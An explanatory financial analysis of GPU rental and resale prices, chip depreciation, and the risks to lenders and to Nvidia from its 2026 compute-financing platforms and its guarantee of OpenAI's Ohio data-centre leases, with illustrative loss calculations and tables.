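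Nvidia also gave rental prices. Renting an H100, which succeeded the A100, cost about $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. The median on-demand price, which customers pay without a long contract, rose from about $2.00 in October to $2.70 in June. The newer B200 cost roughly $5.30 to $7.05 an hour.

Independent data support the claim about the A100. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September study by a company that sells GPU rental data, found that customers were renting 90% of the A100 capacity it tracked, up from 74% six months earlier. A100 rents rose 20% in that time, although providers offered 13% more capacity. Ornn also calculated that an A100 in constant use could produce a million tokens (fragments of text) from one open model for $0.12, versus $0.27 on an H100 and $0.15 on a B200. On a different type of model, the B200 was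 cheapest. The comparison is rough because the A100 and H100 measurements came from different setups, but it suggests that old chips can compete for some work if their rent is low enough.

The software argument is weaker, because updates also help newer chips. If an update makes an A100 20% faster and a B200 30% faster, the A100 does more work but becomes less competitive. The A100 may also be an unusually favourable example, because its servers run in ordinary air-cooled data centres, many of which can't house newer racks such as the GB200.

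### Why a working chip can lose most of its value

A chip's physical life, or how long it keeps working, can exceed the five years of a typical equipment lease, as it has for the A100.

A chip's accounting life is the number of years over which its owner spreads the purchase cost. CoreWeave uses six years, according to INDmoney, an Indian investment platform. At that rate, assuming no scrap value, $10 billion of systems would have a book value of $6.67 billion after two years. That figure is the owner's estimate, and a buyer would not have to pay that much.

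A chip's rent is what customers pay to use it now, while its resale price reflects everything a buyer expects to earn from it in future. The resale price therefore falls as the chip ages, even if the rent doesn't. Suppose a chip lasts six years and earns $10,000 a year after electricity and other running costs, and buyers want a 10% return. They would pay about $44,000 for it new, but only about $25,000 after three years.

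| Situation | Years left | Yearly income | Resale price | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 6 | $10,000 | $43,600 | None |
| After two years, income unchanged | 4 | $10,000 | $31,700 | 27% |
| After two years, income halved | 4 | $5,000 | $15,800 | 64% |

Higher chip rents in 2026 are good for lenders, but they don't show that a two-year-old chip would sell for close to its original price.

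### Where the rental prices come from

Nvidia did not name a source for its figures. The one-year series matches an index in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* to the cent. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, surveys more than 100 providers and customers each month and checks their answers against actual deals, some of which it arranges itself. The source of the on-demand series is less clear. Several companies track advertised prices, including AIMultiple, which takes medians from 86 providers' price lists.

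October 2025 was the lowest point in the SemiAnalysis series, so Nvidia's comparison shows the full recovery but none of the earlier decline. According to IntuitionLabs, the H100 rental price in another SemiAnalysis index fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026. That is a drop of 57%, or roughly 30% a year. The size of the recovery is also uncertain, as sources cited in TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* considered the rise more moderate than SemiAnalysis' figure of almost 40%.

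Rents kept rising after Nvidia's post. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two measures of H100 rents in October. Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gave B200 prices from two indexes in early December.

| Chip | Measure | Price per hour | Three months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Completed AI cloud deals, mid-October | $2.74 | Not given |
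| H100 | Advertised median, mid-October | $3.53 | Not given |
| B200 | Ornn index, early December | $8.92 | $6.38 |
| B200 | SemiAnalysis index, early December | $6.62 | $5.52 |

The advertised H100 price was 29% above the price in completed deals, and Ornn's B200 price was 35% above SemiAnalysis's. A lender that relied on the higher price in either case could overestimate a replacement customer's rent by about a third.

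Prices had nevertheless come down from their autumn peaks. By late November, Ornn's index for the B300, a newer chip than the B200, was 24% below its mid-October level. H200 prices had fallen 16% since early November and B200 prices about 9%, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, a newsletter that summarises other outlets' reports. Сизов reported that Ornn's head of markets called a small drop in on-demand prices a one-off and attributed it to a new US rule that stops Chinese companies from renting advanced chips through data centres abroad. The head of one AI cloud estimated that the rule might return about 1 gigawatt of capacity to the market and considered that too little to cause a serious glut.

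### Why a shortage lifts old chips' rents

H100 rents rose, although before late 2025 most people in the industry expected them to fall sharply as Nvidia delivered its faster Blackwell chips, which include the B200. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for AI coding tools, open models and image and video generation, which grew faster than supply. Memory also became much more expensive, so server makers raised their prices and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. AI labs renewed their leases on old clusters, which kept those chips off the market. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rent they had agreed two or three years earlier.

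An old chip's rent depends largely on what else the customer can get. Suppose a new chip does four times as much work as an old one and rents for $6 an hour. A customer who can rent either should pay no more than $1.50 an hour for the old chip, and less if it uses more electricity for the same work. If no new chips are available for six months, the same customer might pay $2.50 for the old one, because the alternative is to wait.

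The effect reverses when supply catches up. INDmoney notes that Nvidia aims to release a new data centre architecture every year. A five-year lease signed in 2026 could therefore still be running after several newer generations are released. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate from June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. More supply would lower rents only if demand grew more slowly than supply, but it would make a shortage less likely to last.

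Ornn's prices for longer contracts allow for a decline in rents. A five-year B200 contract costs 54% as much per hour as a one-month contract. From the three-year and five-year prices, Ornn calculated that the implied rent in years four and five is 31% of the one-month price. For the A100 it is 74%, possibly because most of its decline has already happened. These figures are analysts' estimates, not offers a customer could accept.

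### How KBRA assesses the risk of re-leasing

KBRA's 2026 study *AI Compute Financings* considers re-leasing chips after the original contract. It distinguishes a chip's useful life, during which it still works, from its economic life, during which customers still want it at an attractive price. BCLP applies the same distinction at the end of a lease.

KBRA considers whether the current customer is likely to stay, whether others could use the chips, how much it would cost to switch, and how much electricity the chips need for a given amount of computing. It then looks at what would happen if the contract ended, the same customer extended it, a new customer took over, or the owner replaced the hardware.

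In the illustrative $10 billion deal, the vehicle still owes $2 billion when the five-year lease ends. To repay that over a two-year extension at 7% interest, it would need about $1.1 billion a year, or 55% of the original rent. Ornn's B200 estimates imply that rent in years four and five is about 57% of the average over a five-year contract. Rent in years six and seven would probably be lower, so an extension might fall slightly short of repaying the debt. Replacing the hardware would require new money, and lenders would have to decide whether new or existing investors got paid first.

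KBRA's *AI Compute Infrastructure*, published in July, covers a wider range of financings. Like BCLP, KBRA considers the whole operation, and it concludes that credit quality depends more on how durable the operation's income is than on the chips alone. KBRA's summaries of the two studies give no figures for yearly loss of value or expected recovery after a default, so investors can use them to decide what to examine but not how much to lend.

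A recent case resembles KBRA's third situation, where the owner must find a new customer. Parekh reported that Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips owned by SpaceX. SpaceX is offering them from early 2027 for about $5 an hour each, 23% below the market price of $6.53. If customers rented every chip all year, the discount would cost SpaceX about $670 million. This suggests that a large block of similar chips can be hard to rent out at the market price, even without a default. But $5 is an asking price, and it is more than twice the hourly price in March of a one-year contract for an H100, a chip of the same generation with less memory.

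### The lack of resale prices

Evidence on sales of used chips is much thinner. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li describes selling certified, refurbished GPUs, which confirms a second-hand market exists, but she gives only rental trends, not resale prices. Nishball, Cheang and Fong wrote in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (July 2026) that lenders had no good reference for what GPUs would later be worth. Rental contracts are mostly private, and there was no active derivatives market to show what traders expected.

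Lenders therefore rely mainly on income. They typically lend 70% to 80% of the equipment's value, according to Nishball and colleagues. For AI clouds that Nvidia supports, banks want the cash available each year to be at least 1.3 times the debt payments. The illustrative deal is slightly riskier, because its debt is 80% of the purchase price and its $2 billion of yearly rent covers the $1.60 billion of yearly payments only 1.25 times.

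### The shortfall on $10 billion of systems

INDmoney, citing the Financial Times, reports industry estimates that GPUs lose 20% to 30% of their value each year. The calculation below uses 25%, 30% and 40% to include a worse case. If the customer defaults after two years, the vehicle owes $5.84 billion. With d for the yearly loss of value:

Value after two years = $10 billion × (1 − d)²

| Yearly loss | Value after two years | Shortfall | Share of debt recovered |
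|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $5.63 billion | $0.22 billion | 96% |
| 30% | $4.90 billion | $0.94 billion | 84% |
| 40% | $3.60 billion | $2.24 billion | 62% |

Lenders recover everything if the systems lose less than about 24% of their value a year. The figures leave out selling costs and interest during the sale, which would increase the shortfall. They also leave out any support from Nvidia, which could cover part of the shortfall.

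If the default came a year later, the shortfall would be larger in all three cases, because in the third year the systems lose value faster than the vehicle repays its debt. It would be $0.43 billion if the systems lost 25% of their value each year, $1.22 billion at 30% and $2.49 billion at 40%. A smaller initial loan would reduce the shortfall considerably. If the vehicle had borrowed $7 billion instead of $8 billion, with the same final payment of $2 billion, it would owe $5.20 billion after two years. Selling the systems then would repay the lenders in full at a 25% yearly loss, and would leave a shortfall of $0.30 billion at 30% and $1.60 billion at 40%.

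A 40% yearly loss is plausible. The earlier single-chip example produces that loss when income halves in two years, and the H100's rent fell by more than half between late 2023 and February 2026. Late 2023 was also a time of shortage, so lenders who value new systems by the high rents of 2026 could be lending near a similar peak.

### Why defaults and falling chip prices may arrive together

If AI companies earn less than they expected, the weakest stop paying rent. The others cancel orders and sublet capacity they no longer need. Lenders who have repossessed chips then compete with these companies for fewer customers, and rents and resale prices fall. INDmoney calls this wrong-way risk, meaning that protection loses value just when it is needed.

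A lender that treats the chance of default and the size of the shortfall as unrelated can badly underestimate its losses. Suppose conditions have an 80% chance of being good, in which case 2% of customers default and the shortfall is $0.22 billion per deal. Suppose also that a slump has a 20% chance, in which case 30% default and the shortfall is $2.24 billion. On average, 7.6% of customers default and the shortfall is $0.62 billion. Multiplying these averages gives an expected loss of about $47 million per deal. But most defaults happen in the slump, when the shortfall is largest, so the expected loss is actually about $138 million, nearly three times as much.

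Some defaults would do lenders little harm. An AI lab might fail because a rival has a better product, while demand for computing remains strong. The lenders could then lease its systems to someone else, perhaps the rival.

Prices in autumn 2026 made this kind of default more plausible. Phillips (2026) reports in the Axios article *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose while AI token prices fell, and attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. An AI company with a fixed lease doesn't pay the higher rents, but it still earns less for each token. If it failed then, its chips might rent for more than before.

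High rents can't last forever if the companies that pay them can't earn the money back. Phillips reports that AI use has surged but spending on it has slowed sharply, and an economist at the payments company Ramp told him that the heaviest business users were slowing their spending the most. Some AI start-ups already seem to have rented more servers than they need. Brokers told The Information that such companies were looking for others to take over their spare servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). If many more did so, lenders would face falling rents just as the start-ups' finances were weakening.

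## What risk Nvidia would take

Nvidia supplies the systems for the August plan and brought the six financial firms together. On some projects it may also provide residual-value support.

Nvidia takes little direct risk by supplying the systems, since it keeps the sale price even if the customer later stops paying rent. As convener, it has put its name to the plan but has not provided any of the $500 billion. It would take on more risk if it provided residual-value support, because it could then owe money years after the sale.

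Nvidia could also lose money as an investor. In its August quarterly report, Nvidia valued some of its stakes in companies that finance AI infrastructure at $3.3 billion. Nvidia didn't link these stakes to the platforms, but the stakes would probably lose value in the same conditions that hurt chip lenders.

### What "up to 25%" could mean

In the blog post explaining the plan, Nvidia offered support "for up to 25% of an opportunity" in some cases, but it has not disclosed the formula. "Opportunity" could mean the price of the systems, the debt, or the cost of the whole project, including the building. A contract would also have to specify what triggers a payment, how long the support lasts, and whether the cap on it falls as the vehicle repays its debt.

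The quarterly report describes the support as optional for Nvidia, so a financial firm can't require Nvidia to provide it. The firm can still refuse to fund a project without it.

If Nvidia supported every project up to the 25% limit, its support would total $125 billion, assuming that the $500 billion of outside capital covered the projects' full cost. This figure is not a commitment, because Nvidia has not announced support for any project under the plan. If customers paid a tenth of the cost themselves, the projects would cost about $556 billion and the ceiling would be $139 billion.

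The illustrative $10 billion deal shows why the definition matters. If the customer defaulted after two years, the vehicle would still owe $5.84 billion. If the systems had lost 40% of their value each year, they would sell for $3.60 billion, leaving the lenders $2.24 billion short.

Nvidia might have promised to cover the first losses, up to 25% of the purchase price. That limit would be $2.5 billion, so Nvidia would pay the whole $2.24 billion shortfall and the lenders would lose nothing. Or it might have guaranteed only that the systems would be worth at least 25% of the purchase price. They sold for more than that $2.5 billion, so Nvidia would pay nothing and the lenders would bear the whole shortfall.

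Nvidia's wording fits both promises, but it also fits other promises. For example, if Nvidia agreed to pay a quarter of any shortfall, it would owe $0.56 billion.

Broadcom's formulas for its Anthropic deals give results between the two extremes. The calculation below treats the vehicle's debt as the lease amount owed and subtracts the sale price from the guaranteed share.

June formula: 0.85 × $5.84 billion − $3.60 billion = $1.36 billion

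October formula: 0.725 × $5.84 billion − $3.60 billion = $0.63 billion

The next table shows what each promise would cost at other sale prices, in billions of dollars.

| Systems sell for | Lenders' shortfall | First losses up to 2.5 | Minimum value of 2.5 | Broadcom's June formula | Broadcom's October formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 3.60 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0 | 1.36 | 0.63 |
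| 1.60 | 4.24 | 2.50 | 0.90 | 3.36 | 2.63 |
| 0 | 5.84 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 4.96 | 4.23 |

Nvidia described its support as "substantially lower than other compute-financing arrangements". The most it could lose is indeed lower, at $2.5 billion, or about half of what Broadcom's June formula could cost in this example. But Nvidia would lose more in a moderate slump than it would under Broadcom's formula, because Nvidia covers the first losses, whereas Broadcom's formula makes the lenders bear losses up to 15% of the amount owed. Broadcom's formula would cost more only if the systems sold for less than about $2.46 billion, a quarter of their original price.

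The minimum-value promise does little for lenders after an early default, but it could be worth a lot when the lease ends. If the systems lost 25% of their value each year, they would be worth $2.37 billion after five years. At 30% they would be worth $1.68 billion, and at 40% only $0.78 billion. Nvidia would have to pay $0.13 billion, $0.82 billion or $1.72 billion respectively to make up the difference to $2.5 billion. The vehicle would then have more than enough for its final debt payment of $2 billion.

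That protection would require the promise to last five years and apply even if the customer doesn't default. This is a natural reading of Nvidia's phrase, because residual value in ordinary leasing means what equipment is worth when the lease ends. But Broadcom used the same phrase in October for support that takes effect only when the customer defaults. A lender would need to see the contract to know which risk Nvidia was taking.

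### The dispute over circular financing

Critics had accused Nvidia of circular financing well before August. Nvidia replied in its blog post that the platforms were designed to address this concern, since outside investors would provide the money and each financial firm would decide for itself whether a project deserved funding. Morgan Stanley agreed. The bank has an interest in AI financing, but it also helped arrange Broadcom's October deal, so it has no reason to favour Nvidia alone.

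The source of the cash supports Nvidia's argument. Under its 2025 plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, Nvidia would have put its own cash into a customer and received part of it back as orders. In a platform deal, insurers, pension funds and other investors provide the cash to buy the systems. Nvidia pays out only if it has promised support and the systems lose too much value. Investors who could lose money also have a strong reason to turn down a weak customer.

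How useful this check is depends on the undisclosed formula. If Nvidia covered the first $2.5 billion of losses in the illustrative deal and the customer defaulted after two years, the lenders would recover everything unless the systems had lost more than about 42% of their value each year. Without Nvidia's support, they would start losing money at about 24% a year. Lenders with that first-loss coverage would have less reason to study the customer and more reason to study Nvidia. Under the minimum-value promise, lenders would bear most losses from an early default, so their approval of a customer would be better evidence that its business was sound.

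Ben Thompson of Stratechery has described the support as a form of price cut. In the earlier estimate, which used a hypothetical slump, lenders lost an average of $138 million per $10 billion deal across good and bad conditions. If Nvidia covered that loss, the support would cost it about as much as a 1.4% discount.

A discount costs the same in good years and bad, but almost all the cost of the support would come in a slump. In that example, 30% of customers default in a slump, each leaving a shortfall of $2.24 billion. If Nvidia had covered the first losses on fifty such deals worth $500 billion in total, it would owe about $34 billion, well below the theoretical $125 billion, but its sales would probably be falling at the same time.

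Support also has an advantage over a discount because Nvidia can limit it to customers that couldn't otherwise borrow. A general price cut would go to hyperscalers too, even though they can already pay the full price. Support is therefore a cheap way to win extra sales as long as few customers default.

Felix Wang of Hedgeye warned that demand would become more sensitive to credit conditions, which holds even if every investor is independent. Suppose outside investors fund $50 billion of purchases a year and then stop because other AI loans have gone bad. Nvidia would lose those orders even if it had never promised any support and none of its own customers had defaulted. Outside capital makes the financing less circular but gives outside investors more influence over Nvidia's sales.

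Other critics look at Nvidia's deals as a whole. Sridharan and Raghavendra, in *The Guarantor of Last Resort*, point out that Nvidia acts as investor, guarantor, exclusive supplier and customer of last resort. Its direct investments fit the description of circular financing best. By the end of July, Nvidia had $99 billion of equity investments and had committed $25 billion more, some of it to companies that develop AI models and need its chips. A platform deal without Nvidia's support would be much less circular. But if lenders would reject a deal without that support, the sale would still depend on Nvidia's credit, even though others supplied the cash.

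### The guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio leases

On 17 August, a week after announcing the platforms, Nvidia disclosed a much firmer commitment. It had agreed to guarantee part of what OpenAI will owe SB Energy for the Ohio campus's land, power and buildings. The guarantee does not cover the chips inside.

SB Energy will own the campus and OpenAI will be the tenant. Nvidia (2026) also announced it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and be the site's exclusive supplier of AI compute. The guarantee helps because a landlord that borrows to build for one tenant needs that tenant to pay rent for many years, and lenders trust Nvidia's credit more than OpenAI's.

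Nvidia set out the terms in an 8-K, a form that US companies file to report important events, and gave more detail in its quarterly report nine days later.

| Term | What Nvidia disclosed |
|---|---|
| Capacity | About 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment |
| Length of leases | 20 years for each phase |
| Maximum | $105 billion for all the guarantees together |
| Start | In nine phases, the first expected in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029 |
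| Exposure over time | Rises as each phase opens and falls as OpenAI pays |
| Early end | If OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating, among other events |
| Option | Nvidia may choose to support about 3.8 gigawatts more |

Nvidia's fiscal year 2029 runs from early 2028 to January 2029. All nine phases should open between 2028 and 2030, according to Nvidia's blog post *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. News reports have not always matched Nvidia's filings. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026), for example, gave the lease length as 10 years. The filings are the better source because Nvidia signed the guarantees and is legally responsible for what it tells investors.

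Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion, according to reports cited in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). If that figure was for the site's full 8 gigawatts, more than half of the reduction came from covering only part of the site, rather than from taking less risk per gigawatt. The final cap is about $24.7 billion per gigawatt, which would come to about $198 billion for the whole site.

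#### When Nvidia would have to pay

Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for its phase begins. Nvidia doesn't owe the main payment until the building meets agreed conditions for being ready for service. This protects Nvidia from paying for a building SB Energy never finishes.

Colette Kress, who was interim chief executive in November, made a similar point that month. She said the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of compute were under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

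Nvidia published a standard form of the guarantee with its quarterly report. If OpenAI misses payments, Nvidia may make them to keep the lease in force, but it doesn't have to. The main steps after that are as follows.

1. The guarantee is triggered if OpenAI becomes insolvent or still hasn't paid when its extra time runs out. The landlord must also have the right to end the lease and intend to do so.
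2. Nvidia checks that these conditions hold and pays certain costs in the meantime.
3. Nvidia chooses whether to take over the lease, have the landlord look for a new tenant, have the landlord offer the property for sale, or let the lease end. It can postpone this choice for up to a year if it keeps paying certain costs.
4. Unless Nvidia takes over the lease, it pays any shortfall between a guaranteed minimum value and what the landlord recovers.

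Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026) quotes the payment rule from the 8-K. Leaving aside the extra costs, it works roughly like this:

Nvidia's payment = guaranteed minimum value − amount recovered from a new lease or sale

If one phase had a guaranteed minimum value of $12 billion and a new lease recovered $7 billion, Nvidia would pay the $5 billion difference. If the new lease recovered $12 billion or more, Nvidia would pay nothing. This guarantee resembles the minimum-value version of the 25% support, but it covers buildings and power. The two may use different formulas, and Nvidia has not said that the Ohio contract is a model for the platforms.

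Nvidia redacted the exact formula from the published form and omitted the schedule of minimum values. The form indicates that some payments would not count toward the cap on an individual guarantee, but redactions hide which ones.

Taking over the lease would avoid the shortfall payment but make Nvidia, or a company it chose, responsible for the rent. That might suit Nvidia if it had another customer ready to move in. In a weak market, Nvidia could be left paying for a very large site it didn't need. Nvidia warns in its quarterly report that it might take on lease obligations for many years.

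#### What Nvidia could recover

OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia. The 8-K, as quoted by the AI industry website The State of AI, describes this duty with the words "any and all", while the quarterly report mentions only "certain losses". The difference may only reflect how the agreement was summarised, but investors can't check because Nvidia did not publish the agreement with the report.

If OpenAI missed a payment because it was temporarily short of cash, it might repay Nvidia later. The promise would protect Nvidia less if OpenAI became insolvent, because Nvidia would probably have to compete with other creditors for whatever was left. Nvidia has also agreed that the landlord's claims against the tenant come before its own. It warned investors that it might not recover its losses promptly or in full.

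The form gives Nvidia some protection. The tenant's parent company guarantees all the tenant's obligations under the lease, and the landlord must generally pursue the parent and any lost-rent insurance while it pursues Nvidia. Money the landlord collects from those sources reduces the most Nvidia could owe, and Nvidia receives anything the landlord collects after Nvidia has paid the shortfall.

The value of the site itself matters more. Nvidia expects other AI labs, cloud providers or enterprises to want the capacity if OpenAI leaves. A site with buildings and gigawatts of power would be hard to reproduce quickly. If OpenAI failed because a rival had better products, that rival might want the site.

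The State of AI is much less confident. It argues that OpenAI would be most likely to default when demand from AI labs is weak and lenders are cautious, so the site would lose value just when Nvidia needed a replacement tenant. It adds that no purpose-built, multi-gigawatt AI campus has ever come up for re-letting. Without a comparable deal, nobody can estimate with much confidence what a second tenant would pay.

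The exclusivity Nvidia received in return could make that search harder, because the parties agreed to use Nvidia's hardware at the site for at least 20 years. A company that wanted to install its own chips, such as Google, might be unable to move in unless Nvidia waived the requirement. Nvidia would then have to choose between keeping a competitor's chips out and reducing its payment under the guarantee.

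#### What Nvidia gets in return

Nvidia estimates that each generation of systems at the Ohio site could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. At its current gross margin of about 75%, that would be $112 billion to $150 billion of gross profit, before research, other operating costs and tax. If OpenAI bought and paid for a full generation before it defaulted, Nvidia's gross profit would exceed the $105 billion cap.

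Nvidia would be worse off if OpenAI defaulted after the leases had begun but before it had bought most of the systems. Starting the guarantees in phases limits this risk, since a default in 2028 would affect only the phases already open. Not all of the potential revenue would result from the guarantee, because OpenAI would probably have bought some of these systems for another site without it.

When asked whether this arrangement was circular, Nvidia answered, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." If OpenAI keeps paying, as intended, Nvidia will never have to. But that doesn't settle whether the arrangement is circular, because Nvidia's credit helps OpenAI secure a site where it must use Nvidia's products. The Ohio guarantee fits the description of circular financing more closely than a platform deal without such support would.

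### Why the $105 billion and the $500 billion must not be added

The $105 billion is the most Nvidia could owe under contracts it has signed, while the $500 billion is what the six firms hope to raise from other people. Adding the two would measure neither Nvidia's risk nor the money available for AI infrastructure.

The Ohio plan mainly supports buildings and power, while the platforms mainly support compute. The two could still overlap if a platform financed chips for the Ohio site or lent money for its buildings. The same project would then involve part of the $500 billion and part of the guarantee. Nvidia and its partners have not said whether that will happen.

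It makes more sense to compare the $105 billion with the hypothetical $125 billion of platform support, since both are limits on what Nvidia might pay. But the $105 billion comes from signed contracts, while the $125 billion assumes that every platform project receives the maximum support, so even their $230 billion total would be a misleading estimate of Nvidia's liabilities.

The risks can still arise together. If OpenAI rented its Ohio chips from a platform vehicle and then failed, Nvidia might owe money to the landlord for the buildings and to the vehicle for the chips. It would also lose future orders, which could hurt it more than the guarantees, since Nvidia estimates that OpenAI could buy roughly $600 billion of its compute through 2030.

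### Nvidia's other support for customers

Nvidia has made several smaller commitments to help customers find data centre space or persuade lenders to trust them. The amounts below are from the August quarterly report.

| Commitment | Amount | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees of AI clouds' data centre leases | Up to $3.5 billion | An AI cloud defaults on its lease |
| Agreements to buy AI clouds' capacity | $36 billion | The AI cloud doesn't sell the capacity to others |
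| Data centre leases meant for other companies | $20 billion | The lease begins and no other company has taken it over |

The lease guarantees shrink over five to seven years as the AI clouds pay their landlords. The AI clouds have also placed $712 million in an escrow account held by a third party. That money could cover about a fifth of Nvidia's maximum loss.

The capacity agreements typically last six years and resemble Nvidia's earlier one with CoreWeave. If another customer offers a better price, the AI cloud can sell to that customer instead, and Nvidia may then receive a share of the revenue. Nvidia therefore benefits when demand is strong, but when demand is weak it has to buy computing power it may not need.

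Nvidia's leases for other companies carry a similar risk, because if no one takes over the leases, Nvidia will have to pay the rent for about 15 years.

Nvidia's guarantees have grown since August and could total $118 billion by 25 October, up from $108.5 billion in the quarterly report, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). If the Ohio cap was still $105 billion, the other guarantees had grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by that date, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This is reassuring but not surprising, since the first Ohio lease won't begin until 2028 at the earliest.

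Nvidia could afford large payments at its current level of profit. It earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Paying the full $118 billion would take less than two quarters of profit at that rate, and the guarantees would not all come due at once.

But Nvidia would probably face the largest claims when its profits were much lower. It has committed to spend $279 billion on supplies and manufacturing capacity, almost all by January 2029, and can cancel or change only some of those orders. In a slump, it might have to pay suppliers for parts it couldn't sell, buy unused capacity from AI clouds and cover defaults on leases, while its investments in AI companies lost value. Support for platform deals would add to those claims.

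## Why no deal had closed by late November 2026

Nvidia offered to support up to 25% of some projects, but many lenders wanted more. Reporters describe this disagreement as the main reason for the delay. Lenders also became more cautious about AI companies during the autumn, and Huang resigned as chief executive in November and returned less than two weeks later.

### From the August announcement to Reuters's October report

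The August announcement suggested that deals would follow soon, but the parties set no date for the first one. Executives told Brush and colleagues that many deals already in preparation would qualify for the plan. Pitcher and colleagues recalled in November that Huang had appeared on CNBC with several of the financial executives, and that David Solomon of Goldman Sachs had called the plan a "pivotal moment of a historic AI investment cycle". *Nvidia lines up Wall Street for a $500bn AI package* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 3% on the news.

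On 1 October Reuters reported that some lenders wanted larger guarantees than Nvidia had outlined. According to the Gulf Times version, the bankers and asset managers Reuters interviewed, some unnamed, doubted that chips could serve as long-term collateral in the way Nvidia claimed. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, said Wall Street was "much more conservative" than Nvidia, which claims its most specialised chips can earn money for a decade.

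Many banks and investors write the chips off over only three or four years because they have too little history to judge what older chips will be worth, according to posttoday's *Nvidia เจอ Wall Street เบรกแผนใช้ชิปค้ำประกันการกู้เงินหนุน AI* (2026), a Thai summary of the Reuters report.

### Why 25% looks too low to a cautious lender

The illustrative $10 billion deal shows how much these assumptions matter. The vehicle borrows $8 billion at 7% and still owes $2 billion after five years. The table compares the vehicle's debt with the value of the systems at the end of each year, in billions of dollars, assuming the systems lose the same amount of value every year until they are worth nothing.

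| Year | Debt owed | Value if chips last ten years | Value if they last four years | Value if they last three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.96 | 9.00 | 7.50 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 5.84 | 8.00 | 5.00 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 4.65 | 7.00 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.37 | 6.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |

With a ten-year life, the systems are always worth more than the debt, so the lenders need no guarantee. With a four-year life, the shortfall reaches $3.37 billion at the end of the fourth year, and with a three-year life, it reaches $4.65 billion at the end of the third.

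Even under the most generous reading of its offer, Nvidia would cover only the first losses up to 25% of the purchase price, or $2.5 billion. To protect lenders fully at the worst moment, it would have to cover about 34% of the price under the four-year assumption and 47% under the three-year one.

The three-year schedule is probably too pessimistic, since customers still rent the six-year-old A100. But the A100 is only one chip, and its rentals have come during a shortage. A lender who may have to sell chips in a slump has some reason to assume a shorter useful life than Nvidia assumes.

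Trzcinka expected investors to ask for higher interest rates, more collateral and stricter loan terms, posttoday reported. Suppose the lenders in the example required the vehicle to repay the whole $8 billion within four years. The debt would stay below the systems' value at the end of every year, even if the chips lasted only four years. But the yearly payment would rise from $1.60 billion to $2.36 billion, more than the $2 billion the customer pays in rent. The rent would have to rise by at least 18%, which would defeat much of the purpose of a plan for customers who can't borrow cheaply.

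A borrower's contract with a reliable customer can replace part of the guarantee. CoreWeave raised an $8.5 billion loan against GPUs because Meta had signed contracts that would bring in the money to repay it, according to posttoday. Many AI clouds have no such contract, and an AI lab that uses the computing power itself has no customer for it. Lenders to these companies would have to rely more on Nvidia.

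The three bankers who told Reuters that Nvidia might need to guarantee every deal were not part of the original financing group, so they could not describe the negotiations from the inside. Their opinion still matters because the six firms have to raise most of the money from other investors, who may share the bankers' doubts. A platform could agree terms with Nvidia and then find too few buyers for the debt.

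### Signs that the terms were changing

Nvidia defended its position in a statement to Reuters, calling its compute a "productive, durable and fungible asset" and saying that its partners assessed each deal independently. "Fungible" here means that one customer's systems can generally do another customer's work. The statement did not include an offer to raise the 25% limit.

One of Reuters's sources nevertheless said that tens of billions of dollars of loans in preparation would probably have strong guarantees and contracts, Gulf Times reported. This suggests that the first deals might give lenders more protection than Nvidia described in August. But the loans might not close, and the source did not say how much of the protection would come from Nvidia.

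Larger guarantees would attract lenders, but they would also weaken Nvidia's answer to complaints about circular financing, because outside investors would bear less of the risk. Reuters cited Morningstar analysts who noted that circular deals and vendor financing, in which a supplier funds its own customers, had played a role in the dot-com boom and bust.

The first deal was probably the hardest to agree because it would set a precedent for the others. Pitcher and colleagues wrote that the partners hoped to make chip financing a standard type of investment. Standard terms make it difficult to give one borrower much better support than the next, so a concession that cost little on a single deal could become expensive if every later borrower expected it. Across $500 billion of projects, every extra 10 percentage points of support would add $50 billion to the most Nvidia could owe.

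### What The Wall Street Journal reported on 18 November

One hundred days after the announcement, Pitcher and colleagues reported in The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, that the firms had not deployed any capital.

The parties were still discussing the first customer deal backed by Nvidia chips and did not expect to complete it before 2027, according to 金融界's summary of the newspaper's report. The delay therefore seems to have come before signing, not from lenders waiting for the first equipment to arrive before making a staged payment.

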